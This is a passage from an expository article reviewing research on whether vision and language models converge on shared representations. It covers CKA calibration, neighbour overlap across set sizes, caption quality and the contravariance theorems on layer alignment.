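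Suppose a small language model's highest CKA with a vision model is 0.50 and its calibration threshold is 0.20, while a larger language model's highest CKA is 0.60 and its threshold is 0.45. After calibration, their scores are 0.30/0.80 = 0.38 and 0.15/0.55 = 0.27, so the larger model no longer has the higher score.

The table shows the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, averaged over vision models.

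| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia was the only family in which CKA rose faster than the threshold, and its upward trend remained after calibration. When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth instead of searching for the best match, calibration didn't change the direction of CKA's trend in any family. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

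Neighbour overlap has the same baseline in every layer, so calibration hardly affects its trends. But a few very large activations can apparently determine whether larger models look more or less aligned. Huh and colleagues capped extreme activations before scaling each activation vector to the same length. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the correlation between overlap and model size was 0.84 with capping and −0.92 without it. For CKA, the correlation fell from 0.70 to −1.00 without capping.

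### Neighbours among millions

Whether an input counts as a neighbour depends on what else is in the set. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Back into Plato's Cave* that, in a set of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car in a different pose. The two models then no longer agree, even though both choices are sensible.

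Koepke and colleagues compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA 3B. Their nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 10) fell from 0.135 among 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. The lower score is still about 12,000 times the chance level, so calibration would not remove it, but it means that an image and its caption shared less than a tenth of one neighbour on average. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets.

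Overlap stayed stable when the researchers kept k at 1 per cent of the set's size as the set grew, about the same proportion as the original k of 10 in a set of 1,024. Likewise, the trend with language-model strength disappeared among a million pairs with k = 10 but returned with k = 10,000. This suggests that the "local" neighbourhoods of the Aristotelian hypothesis are fairly coarse groupings, such as kinds of object.

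Shi and colleagues agree that a larger set with the same k tests a finer scale, and attribute at least part of the collapse to this. But in their measurements, when the number of inputs grew tenfold, vision and language models kept about 27 per cent of their overlap, two vision models kept about 62 per cent, and two language models trained from different random seeds kept about 98 per cent. The change of scale was the same for all, so fine detail does seem to differ more between vision and language models than between models of the same kind.

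Koepke and colleagues also found that the choice of measure made a large difference when they compared vision and language models using ImageNet photographs and detailed captions written by a language model. Agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement among vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by RSA with a rank correlation. Both kinds of model share the few directions of greatest variation, which dominate CKA, but they agree less on the full order of the distances between inputs.

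Koepke and colleagues compare the two kinds of model to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular species perceives it. The 2024 paper that proposed the Platonic hypothesis had acknowledged that images and text may contain different information, which would limit how far their representations could align.

### Newer models and better captions

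Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend predicted the alignment of newer language models on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than their average did, and alignment seemed to have levelled off. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

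The captions may have been part of the problem. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) correlated the alignment of 21 language models with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short and often uninformative captions, but 0.66 with detailed, human-written captions for another set of images. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so quality seems to matter more than length. Alignment also correlated with scores on science questions (0.73), but not significantly with scores on school mathematics.

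Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and 10 neighbours, so their results concern the coarse scale and do not conflict with the collapse among millions of pairs. With good captions, their best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. These pairs also scored higher than CLIP's image and text representations did with each other, although CLIP had learned to match images with captions.

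### Why would networks agree at all?

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to favour simple solutions, which may steer large networks away from needlessly complicated ones.

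They also give a mathematical argument that covers different kinds of data:

1. Suppose the world is a series of distinct events, and that each event has exactly one image and one sentence.
2. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs.
3. With enough data and capacity, the dot product between its responses to observations a and b becomes log[P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))] plus a constant. The logarithm measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance.
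4. Two images occur together exactly as often as the corresponding sentences do, so the image and text networks learn the same dot products, apart from the constant.

Centring removes the constant, so linear CKA between the two networks would be 1. The argument therefore implies that the networks agree on every distance, which is a much stronger claim than shared neighbours can support.

Its first assumption is also unrealistic, because images and text can't always convey the same information. A sentence can't fully convey what a solar eclipse looks like, nor can a photograph convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions improved alignment, as we would expect if missing information were limiting it. In the ImageNet experiment, however, the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words per caption, when vision and language models still agreed much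 less than two vision models did, so the two kinds of model seem to organise even the information they share differently.

Shared data could explain much of the coarse agreement. Koepke and colleagues find it unsurprising that models trained on overlapping internet data learn the same broad categories. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that a representation depends on both the model and the test inputs, so models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment by themselves. Huh and colleagues also mention a social cause, which is that researchers often build systems to imitate human reasoning and favour designs that suit existing hardware.

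Cleaner or more plentiful training data can also increase agreement without any change in a network's size. In the linear networks that Umar and Laio analysed, the correlation between what two networks learn is

S / [S + 1/(α − 1)],

where S is the ratio of signal to noise and α, which must be above 1 here, is the number of training examples per input dimension. With five examples per dimension, raising S from 0.1 to 10 raises the correlation from 0.29 to 0.98. Noise in the labels of real images similarly reduced agreement between nonlinear networks.

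Networks can agree more while their predictions get worse. According to a companion formula for networks with fewer examples than dimensions, going from 0.1 to 0.5 examples per dimension more than triples the correlation if signal and noise are equally strong. By the standard theory of linear regression, the same increase raises the error in predicting the underlying rule's output on new inputs by almost half, because the networks fit more of the noise.

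The training method can matter more than the amount of data. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to compress and rebuild their inputs. This task does not fix the distances in the hidden layer, because the output weights can compensate for stretching. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of networks reached a CKA of 0.99 at any finite sample size. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pairs reliably reached it with 4,096 or more examples.

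The large vision and language models in these studies differ in size, data and training together, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right. Closer agreement also would not show that the models had learned a representation of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the familiar objection that matching structure does not determine what a representation represents.

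### Must good solutions to hard tasks align?

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) develops a set of theorems from the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. It distinguishes two kinds of alignment between layers. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear transformation plus a shift maps one layer's activations exactly onto the other's without merging distinct points. They are strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from order and scale. Both definitions apply to each unit's total input, before the ReLU or similar function.

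Their first theorem shows when weak alignment implies strong alignment. For ReLU networks, the idea is roughly this:

1. Suppose networks A and B are weakly aligned at two successive layers.
2. A ReLU unit in A bends the network's function wherever the unit's total input crosses zero. If the next layer uses the unit, the bend appears there too.
3. A linear transformation plus a shift can't remove a bend, so B's next layer must bend for the same inputs.
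4. B must therefore have a unit that crosses zero for those inputs, which makes it a rescaled version of A's unit.

The theory measures a task's difficulty by the smallest number of units whose bends a layer needs to solve it. If a layer has 100 units and the task needs 80 of them, at least 80 per cent must match. By a second theorem, if two minimal networks (ones without redundant units) are weakly aligned at their last layer, their earlier layers are strongly aligned for all but a vanishingly small set of possible weights. Approximate versions of both theorems allow for small errors.

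For transformers, the theorems predict matching units inside each block, but only weak alignment in the residual stream that the blocks add to. This fits the slight preference for the original axes that de Varda and colleagues found in language models.

Even an exact match of this kind does not guarantee a high CKA. Suppose two ReLU layers each have two units, which carry the same two uncorrelated features with equal variance. We multiply the first unit by ten in network A and the second by ten in network B, and adjust the outgoing weights so that neither network's output changes. The layers are still both weakly and strongly aligned, but the features' variances are now 100 and 1 in A, and 1 and 100 in B. Linear CKA is

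(100 × 1 + 1 × 100) / (100² + 1²) = 0.02.

If each network had ten copies of a different feature, CKA would fall to 0.20 for the same reason. RSA has the same weakness. So does neighbour overlap, because an input's nearest neighbours have similar values of the first feature in A but of the second in B. Weak alignment therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on these measures, but Yamins and Nayebi prove that a nearly perfect linear CKA guarantees a close match after rotation and uniform scaling, and therefore something close to weak alignment.

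A falling CKA in the Platonic debate could thus reflect changes in scale or duplication that don't matter for the networks' tasks. Yamins and Nayebi suggest removing such differences before computing CKA or RSA. They also predict that, among networks that perform well, regression should track behaviour better than CKA or RSA because it can compensate for these differences. A 2024 study by Yiqing Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but many of its networks had random filters and performed poorly, so the theory doesn't cover them.

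It is uncertain whether the theory applies to large models. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether trained networks and brains are close enough to minimal, and whether training avoids the exceptional weights. Their strongest result also assumes that the two networks already match at the last layer. Networks that solve the same task may meet this condition, but a model that predicts text and a model that classifies photographs have different outputs, so the theorem alone is no reason to expect them to converge.
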